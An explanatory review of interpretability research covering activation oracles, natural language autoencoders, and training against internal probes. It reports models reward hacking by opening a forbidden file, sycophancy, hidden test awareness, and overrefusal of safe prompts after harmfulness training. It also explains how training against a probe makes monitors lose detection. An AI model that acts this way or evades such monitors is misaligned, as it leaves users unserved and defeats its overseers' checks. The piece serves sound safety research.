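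To test this, researchers need an internal state whose content they already know. Jack Lindsey created such states by adding the direction for a chosen concept to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that models can sometimes report the added concept.

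A correct report could still be a guess, but several comparisons help rule this out. Suppose a model reports an injected concept in 30 of 100 trials. If it also reports one in 30 of 100 trials without an injection, it has detected nothing. If it reports one in only 2 of those, it has probably detected something, but the injection might just make it more likely to say yes. Researchers can check this by asking unrelated questions to which the answer is no. They can also ask the model to name the concept. If there are 50 equally likely concepts, a model that guesses would average about 0.6 correct names in 30 cases, so 20 correct names would be strong evidence against guessing.

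A model's report of an injected concept is better evidence of introspection if the model says that something is unusual before it writes anything related to the concept. Adding a direction for "ocean" makes a model more likely to write about the sea, whether or not it can detect the change. Once it has written about waves, it can infer the injected concept from its own text, as any reader could. Even an early report concerns only an artificial disturbance, so it doesn't show that the model can describe the ordinary computation behind a loan decision or a diagnosis.

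A model might also be able to report only some kinds of internal content. In cognitive science, global workspace theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes at once, and that people can report only the contents that reach a shared workspace, where many other processes can use them. Gurnee and colleagues applied this idea to language models in a July 2026 paper. If the comparison is right, what a model can put into words depends on how widely the rest of the network can use it. In the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the intermediate result "Texas" could serve many other purposes, so a model might well be able to report it. The rough sum near 92 seems to serve only the choice of the final number. A model could then be unable to describe that sum even if training had made it very honest, and researchers would need some other way to read it.

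### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers call the other model the subject, and the oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built their oracles in three steps.

First, they run the subject on some text and save its activations from one layer. Next, they write a prompt for the oracle that contains the number of that layer, one placeholder for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes the prompt, they add each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

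h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h so that unusually large activations don't overwhelm the oracle and unusually small ones still affect it. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), the rescaled v is (0, 5), and adding it to h gives (3, 9). The oracle then answers the question in words.

The oracle trains on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions that the subject received at the start of a conversation, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In a third group, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the saved activations. Examples of this last kind can be made from any text because they need no labels.

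Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on subjects with known secrets. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the subject's internals. In another, the subject followed hidden instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles' training data included no activations from models with secrets, so this is a fairly demanding test. But an auditor who relied on the oracle for the secret word would still have been wrong about four times in five.

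### Answers that come from the reader

A correct answer from the oracle doesn't prove that the subject's activations contained that answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that text. Suppose a customer writes "I have asked three times and nobody has replied", and an auditor wants to know whether the subject represented the customer as angry. The oracle could reconstruct the sentence and infer the anger from it, even if the subject had not represented the customer as angry.

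One check is to give an ordinary language model the same text and the same question. If it does as well as the oracle, the oracle's success is little evidence about the subject. Secret words are a better test than sentiment because the word appears nowhere in the text, although a good hint may still let a reader guess it.

An oracle's answer can also come from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording of the questions changed the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a request about electronic locks, it gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

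### Blind spots in trained oracles

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the particular model an auditor wants to examine can make it worse at revealing what the auditor wants to know. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, each with one of five secret words, then trained oracles on the copies' activations. The table shows how often three kinds of oracle named the word, for copies that gave hints and had been trained only on the word game.

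| Oracle's training activations | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A subject with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A subject with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Probes could still detect the word inside the oracle that failed to say it, and the researchers traced the failure to changes in its middle and later layers. The oracle probably learned to ignore traces of the word because they were present throughout its training, whatever the right answer to the question was. For subjects trained to refuse all questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between oracles were smaller.

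The 94% is much higher than the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues obtained on a similar game. The two teams used different subject models and took activations from different parts of the conversation, so neither figure shows how reliable oracles are in general. An auditor would do better to use an oracle trained on the original model, if one exists, and should not treat the oracle's failure to mention a concept as evidence that the concept is absent.

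### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder in May 2026. Unlike an oracle, it doesn't need training questions with known answers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it compresses an activation into a passage of text instead of a list of features.

A first model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation as ĥ. Training minimises

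‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

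This formula doesn't require readable text, so the two models could develop a private code, and early versions did sometimes produce garbled descriptions while their scores improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text and added a KL penalty. They also tested for codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

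A stronger check is to edit a description and see whether the subject's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the poem with a word such as "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of how the model would be scored, and the model became much more likely to follow the user's request instead of the scoring rule. The edit didn't include any particular answer, so it can't have worked just by making one word more likely.

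The descriptions have also helped researchers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the answer began, and in one case before the user had mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found translated questions paired with answers left in the original language.

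The same paper used an autoencoder to look for signs that a model recognised a test without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in its own words. Nobody can observe the correct rate directly, so the researchers checked that the measured rate fell, or at least didn't rise, when they made the questions more realistic. The method also missed some cases, since on one evaluation the models mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did.

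A verbaliser can also draw on knowledge in its own weights. In an audit of a model with a hidden objective, the descriptions sometimes named a fictitious Oxford study that the model had learned about in training. The autoencoder's training data never mentioned the study, but its verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned about the study too. Such descriptions are still useful to an auditor because they reveal something the audited model learned, but they are weaker evidence that the activation being described represented the study. Giving the same verbaliser activations from a version of the model that had never learned about the study would help to show whether the mentions came from the activations or from the verbaliser's weights.

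### What a good reconstruction fails to check

The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports that in the Claude Opus 4.6 descriptions, 64% of claims about general themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people and things and 24% of claims about other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

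A small example shows why the training doesn't remove such errors. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for the topic of a text and one for which king it mentions. The average activation is (0, 0), and this text gives (2, 0.2). If a description has the right topic but the wrong king, the activation reconstructed from it might be (2, −0.2). The squared error is then 0.4² = 0.16, compared with 4.04 for guessing the average, so the description explains 96% of the variance even though one of its two claims is false.

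Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured this in an autoencoder released for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. It clearly did for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be present. Replacing the important words throughout a description ruined the reconstruction, while paraphrasing did not. The reconstruction score mostly measured whether the description had the gist of the text.

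*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* went further by training an autoencoder that started from deliberately false summaries. After reinforcement learning, it explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the 70% for one that started from honest summaries. Yet only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. For the honest version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Both versions usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction. The experiments used one fairly small model and less data than the original work, so the effect may be weaker in larger models. Even so, they show that a good reconstruction score doesn't prove that a description is true.

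### Training a model to be easier to read

If an activation doesn't contain a detail, no reader can recover it honestly. Dingeto therefore changed the subject instead of the reader. His method, RECAP, adds simple linear predictors to the subject while it trains. Each predictor tries to read some chosen content from the activations, such as whether a particular word appeared earlier, and training minimises

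prediction loss + w · loss of the added predictors

where w sets how much weight the second term gets. The correct answers come from the text itself, so the subject can't satisfy the predictors by making its activations simpler.

Dingeto first tested this on small models and artificial stories, where he knew which facts each activation could contain. With ordinary training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes in all five runs, using false statements to pass on information. A separately trained reconstructor could not use most of these statements, which exposed the codes. With RECAP, the codes disappeared and new verbalisers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. The subject's ordinary prediction loss rose by only 0.001.

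The results were more mixed for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. New probes could detect 64 chosen words almost perfectly, but a new verbaliser stated the chosen content correctly only 44–46% of the time, compared with nearly 0% without RECAP. The probes were more useful as a check on the verbaliser. When Dingeto edited descriptions to include false claims but still reconstruct well, a probe on the RECAP model ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time. A probe on the ordinary model did so 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

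The developer has to choose the content in advance, so RECAP can't find a concern that nobody thought of. Finding such concerns is the main attraction of a free description. RECAP also makes the content readable but doesn't make the model use it.

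## Training on a model's internal representations

In November 2026, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire proposed mechanistic shaping, a method for controlling which concepts a model expresses and which ones its outputs depend on. It adds rules about a model's internals to the training objective. If many networks reach the same loss, such a rule can select one that works in the intended way.

### Rules about expression and reliance

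The proposal is a constrained training problem:

minimise R(θ) subject to ω(θ) ≤ ε

R is the ordinary loss, ω measures how far the network breaks the rule, and ε is the largest violation the developer accepts. In practice, training minimises a sum:

R(θ) + λ · ω(θ)

This is an ordinary penalty, so it may leave the violation above ε. The method differs from other penalties in that the developer calculates ω using a model's activations.

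Suppose a model screens résumés. A rule against expressing gender limits what the model writes or represents, so its report on an applicant must not mention her gender. Under a rule against relying on gender, the model may still represent her gender internally, but her score must stay the same if only her gender changes. Fel and colleagues point out that an outside judge can see whether a résumé mentions gender but not whether the score depends on it. A model can also rely on a concept without expressing it. For example, it has to recognise danger to refuse a dangerous request, but it shouldn't write anything dangerous.

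To penalise expression, the researchers score a model's text with a probe and subtract the result from the reward. To penalise reliance, they use attributions, but for a direction inside the network instead of an input. The simplest version is the average of

(∇s(z) · v)²

Here z is the list of activations at a chosen layer, s is the score the rest of the network computes from them, and ∇s(z) is the gradient of that score. The unit vector v points in the direction the activations move when the concept changes.

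For example, a layer of the résumé screener might have two activations, with weights of 1 and 0.5 in the score. Changing an applicant's gender changes the activations by (0.6, 0.8), so her score changes by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, and the penalty is 1. If training changes the weights to 0.8 and −0.6, her score changes by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the penalty is 0. But the output of a probe with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 still changes by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so her gender is as easy to read from the activations as before.

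Other versions of the penalty use other attributions. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by how strongly the concept is present in the example. Shuffle replaces that strength with the value from another example and measures how much the score changes. Fel and colleagues proved that all these penalties select the same networks at any positive λ if the activations are fixed, the score is a weighted sum of them, and some network with the lowest possible loss also obeys the rule.

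In the lending example, a network with a weight of 1 on income and 0 on postcode fits the records perfectly, so even a tiny penalty on postcode reliance is enough to select it. The penalty involves a trade-off only if removing that reliance makes the network less accurate.

### Choosing the direction

The rule needs a good direction v, which the training data may not provide. In the lending records, where the postcode figure is always twice the income figure, comparing applicants with high and low postcode figures gives the direction (1, 2), scaled to length 1. In every network that fits the records, the income weight plus twice the postcode weight equals 1, so they all get the same penalty of 0.2. The bank would need some pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode, which would give the direction (0, 1).

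The researchers usually estimate v as the average activations on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. A probe's weights can point in a different direction, because training adjusts them to separate the examples as well as possible, which can include cancelling out unrelated variation. In one comparison on bird images, networks trained with the difference between averages classified about 90% of the hardest group correctly, compared with about 80% for networks trained with a probe's direction.

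### Birds and backgrounds

Those images came from Waterbirds, a standard test that combines photographs of birds with land and water scenes. Fel and colleagues made a version with 2,066 training birds in which every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, so a network could get every training label right from the background alone. The 256 test birds each appear on both backgrounds, and the main measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

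The researchers trained all the layers of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and averaged the results over three random seeds. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. With reliance penalties, it was between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the attribution.

The information missing from the training labels came from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. The researchers used these pairs to find the direction that represents the background, without needing to know the species. This is little extra data, but only someone who already suspected the background would know to collect it.

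The direction also has to be updated during training. When the researchers fixed it at the start, accuracy improved, but the network began to represent the background in another direction, where the penalty had no effect. They therefore re-estimated the direction every 100 training steps in the main experiments. In a separate test with ten seeds, updating it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to about 95% after the first update, and accuracy stayed there. With 5,000 steps between updates, the network's reliance on the background grew back before the next update.

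Rules can also depend on context. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise golf balls from the tee if one was visible and from the ball otherwise. In images with a tee, covering the tee lowered the classifier's score for "golf ball" by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. The rule used features from a sparse autoencoder, so nobody had to mark tees in the training images.

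### Chest X-rays

An experiment on chest X-rays tested whether an AI system could choose the concepts to penalise. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for training on balanced data.

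The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 images that activated each of 120 sparse autoencoder features and asked it how likely each feature was to be a misleading cue. One version of the instructions did not mention drains, though it gave medical devices as an example. Penalties based on the features Claude chose matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases.

This could help with one of the main weaknesses of such rules, that somebody has to think of the concept first. But the evidence is thin. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers also used the chosen features to sort 600 images they had already balanced for drains, so the drain labels still played an indirect part.

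### Sycophancy

Somebody who looked for the drains in the X-ray data could find them, but sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, can be much harder to locate. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3, an open language model, became considerably more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Fel and colleagues followed up this finding. To measure sycophancy, the researchers ask a factual multiple-choice question, tell the model that its answer is wrong, and count how often it changes the answer.

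A language model classified less than 1% of the training replies as sycophantic, with a higher rate among the rejected replies than the preferred ones. The likely cause of OLMo's sycophancy is a difference between the models that wrote the replies. Most preferred replies came from Qwen3-32B and most rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic. OLMo may have learned this difference from the data as a whole, even though very few individual replies were sycophantic.

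Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. Filtering, reward penalties and special prompts all worked about as well as lowering the learning rate, so they reduced sycophancy only by losing some of the model's gains from DPO. A Gradient × Input penalty kept sycophancy near its pre-DPO level while preserving nearly all the gains on six benchmarks. The penalty also worked on models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters.

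However, other reliance penalties, including Shuffle, failed on this task even though they had worked on Waterbirds. A developer can't assume that a penalty will transfer from one problem to another. The test is also one-sided, because a model that keeps defending wrong answers would score well.

### Reading a forbidden file

The next experiment used an expression penalty against reward hacking. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine given numbers into a target number. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. A file held the exact value, but the instructions told the model not to open it. A correct answer on attempt n earned

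0.8 + 0.2 / n

so a model that knew the target could solve the problem at once and earn 1, and one that needed two attempts earned 0.9.

A probe scored each run for signs of a prohibited action, and the researchers compared its score with the scores of other runs on the same problem. At full strength, the penalty was 0.4 times the number of standard deviations by which the run's score exceeded the average. A run that opened the file, earned 1 and scored 1.5 standard deviations above average would end up with 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. An honest run that earned 0.9 and scored 0.5 standard deviations below average would end up with 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, so the honest run would now have the higher reward.

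Under ordinary training, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of runs to opening it in 100% within ten updates, and it stopped solving problems honestly. With the penalty, it almost stopped opening the file, and by the end it solved 96–98% of problems honestly. Discarding the runs in which the model opened the file worked for only one of three random seeds.

The researchers then gave the same models chess puzzles with a forbidden file containing the best move, without any further training.

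| Model | Opened the chess file | Solved the puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary training on the number task | 99% | 1% |
| Training with the penalty | At most 0.4% | 48–71% |

The model therefore seems to have learned something more general from the penalty than avoiding one file. But "honestly" here means only without opening the file. In the number task, the target was always the lowest value in the range, so the model could also succeed by learning this coincidence, a shortcut the penalty did not rule out.

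### Harmful answers

In the last experiment, the reward came entirely from the internal score. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct modified to seldom refuse. A frozen copy of each original model read the new answers, and the reward depended on how strongly the copy's activations pointed in a direction for harmfulness. The researchers compared this with a method by Libon and colleagues, which trains the model directly to lower a probe's score on its own activations. The table gives the average harmfulness of answers to a set of harmful prompts, where 0 is best, and the share of safe prompts that the models answered.

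| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Other safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before training | 0.70 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral, direct training on the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 67% |
| Llama before training | 0.71 | 98% | 89% |
| Llama, direct training on the probe | 0.19 | 90% | 86% |
| Llama, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 81% |

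The researchers chose model versions partly by requiring them to answer at least 80% of the first set of safe prompts. The last column shows results on safe prompts they did not use for this choice. On these, the Mistral model that gave almost no harmful answers left a third of the questions unanswered, which would be a serious defect in a product.

Longer training made the answers worse. The Mistral model answered only 40% of safe prompts after 400 updates, and the Llama model answered 58% after 1,000. Their answers to harmful prompts had turned into long moralising passages or strings of refusals, which got low harmfulness scores. The models were therefore hacking the reward, even though it came from a frozen copy that training couldn't change. The researchers ran each setting with only one random seed.

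### When the measure becomes the target

All these methods optimise a measure that developers might also want to use as a monitor. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of cases and a probe detects 90% of the cheating, so the probe raises an alarm in 9% of all cases. After training to lower the probe's score, alarms drop to 1%. The model may now cheat in 1.1% of cases, with the probe still detecting 90% of the cheating, or it may still cheat in 10% of cases, with the probe detecting only a tenth of it. The alarm rate is the same either way, so the developer needs other evidence to know which has happened.

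Fel and colleagues call this kind of loss of detection circumvention. They avoid the more common term "obfuscation" because it suggests that the model intends to hide something, whereas gradient descent just follows whatever direction still lowers the training loss. In their experiments, a penalised concept sometimes moved to a different direction, sometimes disappeared from the layer, and sometimes stayed there in a form that the original probe missed. They therefore define five levels of monitoring, each letting the monitor differ more from the original.

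| Level | Monitor used after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer |
| 4 | A probe at a different layer |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output |

Success at the fifth level doesn't establish that anybody can still find the concept inside the trained model.

In the language experiments, a new linear probe was usually enough. The next table gives balanced accuracy for the forbidden file and AUROC for the other tests. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it. On both measures, a perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

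| Experiment | Original probe before | Original probe after | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Forbidden file, score used only as a reward | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Forbidden file, direct training on the probe | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, direct training on the probe | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

The original probe worked much better when its score affected only which answers earned a high reward, but it failed when gradient descent could also change the activations it read. In the harmfulness experiment, the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86 when it was used only as a reward. Libon and colleagues claim in their paper's title to train against probes "without losing monitorability". By these results, that is true only if the developer trains a new probe afterwards instead of continuing to use the old one.

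An outdated probe can be worse than no probe. After 400 updates of direct training, the Mistral model's original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87. Original probes at many other layers had also lost accuracy, so switching to another old probe would not have solved the problem.

Results on Waterbirds were more mixed. At the last layer, some penalties left the original background probe almost perfect. The most accurate penalties reduced it to about chance, and new nonlinear probes failed too, which suggests that the layer no longer contained the background. Gradient × Input allows this because its penalty is small both when the score ignores the background and when the layer doesn't contain it. Applying the penalties at a middle layer instead gave lower worst-group accuracy, at 86–94%, but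 the original probe stayed at 0.98 or above. Some older methods, which remove a concept from the activations instead of penalising reliance on it, made the linear probes fail at that layer, but a new nonlinear probe still found the background with an AUROC above 0.98.

A bird classifier can safely stop representing the background, but a language model that stopped representing harmfulness couldn't use that concept to refuse harmful requests.

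The researchers tested the new probes on the forbidden file by running text written by the original model through the trained one. This checks whether the trained model still represents a prohibited action when it reads about one, but not whether a probe would catch the rare cases in which the trained model itself breaks the rule.

### Toxic replies

An earlier study also found that the effect on probes depends on how developers train against them. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained the small language model Gemma-3-1B to respond to toxic online comments. In one experiment, they generated five replies to each comment, used either a probe or an ordinary text classifier to choose the most and least toxic, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They then tested two probes that had not been used in the fine-tuning and two new ones trained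 after it.

| What chose the training pairs | Toxic replies | AUROC of reserve probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Surprisingly, probes worked worst after training with the text classifier, which never used the model's activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs with a probe makes the model more likely to preserve the distinction the probe detects. The probe's scores were also fixed before DPO began, so training could not lower them by changing activations, although this doesn't explain why probes worked worse after training with the text classifier.

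In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty, letting gradients pass through the probe. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies to 38%, and the penalty held it to 35%. The probes used in training had an AUROC of 0.942–0.958, slightly below the 0.974 measured after ordinary fine-tuning, while new probes reached 0.957–0.973. Training directly on a probe again made that probe perform worse, but the drop was much smaller than in Goodfire's experiments.

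These results are weak because they come from one random seed, and with 100 test prompts the difference between 35% and 38% is three replies. Wehner and Fritz also can't tell whether their probe-based DPO removed toxic reasoning or only toxic replies. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that penalising a model's written reasoning can cause a similar problem.

### Whether to train on interpretability

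The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". People who share this view want to keep the tools out of training so that they remain an independent check, much as developers keep test data separate. If a probe that had no influence on a model detects no problem, that is some evidence that the model behaves well. The same result is much weaker evidence if training optimised the probe's score, because the developer would then expect it however the model behaves. A mistake would also be hard to notice, since training would have damaged the tool that should reveal it.

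The argument for training on internals is that some requirements can't be expressed any other way. In the Waterbirds training set, no label distinguishes the bird from its background, and the OLMo data contained almost nothing sycophantic to remove. Tom McGrath argues in Goodfire's *intentional design* that using internals could let people guide training with feedback in ordinary language. He expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, because by then a model has formed most of the representations a rule would refer to. In February 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended research on using internals in training.

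Supporters also question how independent a monitor can be. Developers who see a model cheating may adjust its rewards until the monitor stops flagging it, which selects for models that evade the monitor even if no gradient passes through it. Ordinary training can also change what probes detect, as training with the text classifier did in the toxicity study. Keeping a probe out of training therefore protects it less than the comparison with test data implies, but it still avoids the direct pressure that did the most damage in Goodfire's experiments.

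Fel and colleagues argue that the failures they found follow predictable patterns and leave signs that a suitable new probe can detect, so researchers should measure the risk instead of avoiding the technique. Their argument is persuasive for the failures they studied. But they accept that there may be others, and they say they do not yet know whether their mostly favourable results will hold for the largest models and training runs.

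The results of training on internals are easier to check when a developer has other evidence of the behaviour. When a model opens a forbidden file, the computer records it, so the researchers could confirm that the behaviour had stopped and label examples for new probes. Deception often leaves no such record. A developer who can't recognise it in the outputs will struggle to label examples for a new probe or to confirm that training worked. The strongest reason to train on internals is that outputs sometimes reveal too little, but the experiments come from cases where mistakes are easiest to notice. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability, and a low probe score after this kind of training could easily create such confidence.

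Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, it announced this line of research together with $150 million in new funding at a $1.25 billion valuation. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, and its *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI* invites anyone training or fine-tuning a model to get in touch. In a Latent Space interview, two of its staff discussed turning the research into a platform and named reward hacking and sycophancy among the first problems to address. This doesn't make the results wrong, but they need independent replication, especially the harmfulness results, which rest on single runs. Goodfire has released code, and the models it trained are openly available, so other groups can attempt replication without its help.
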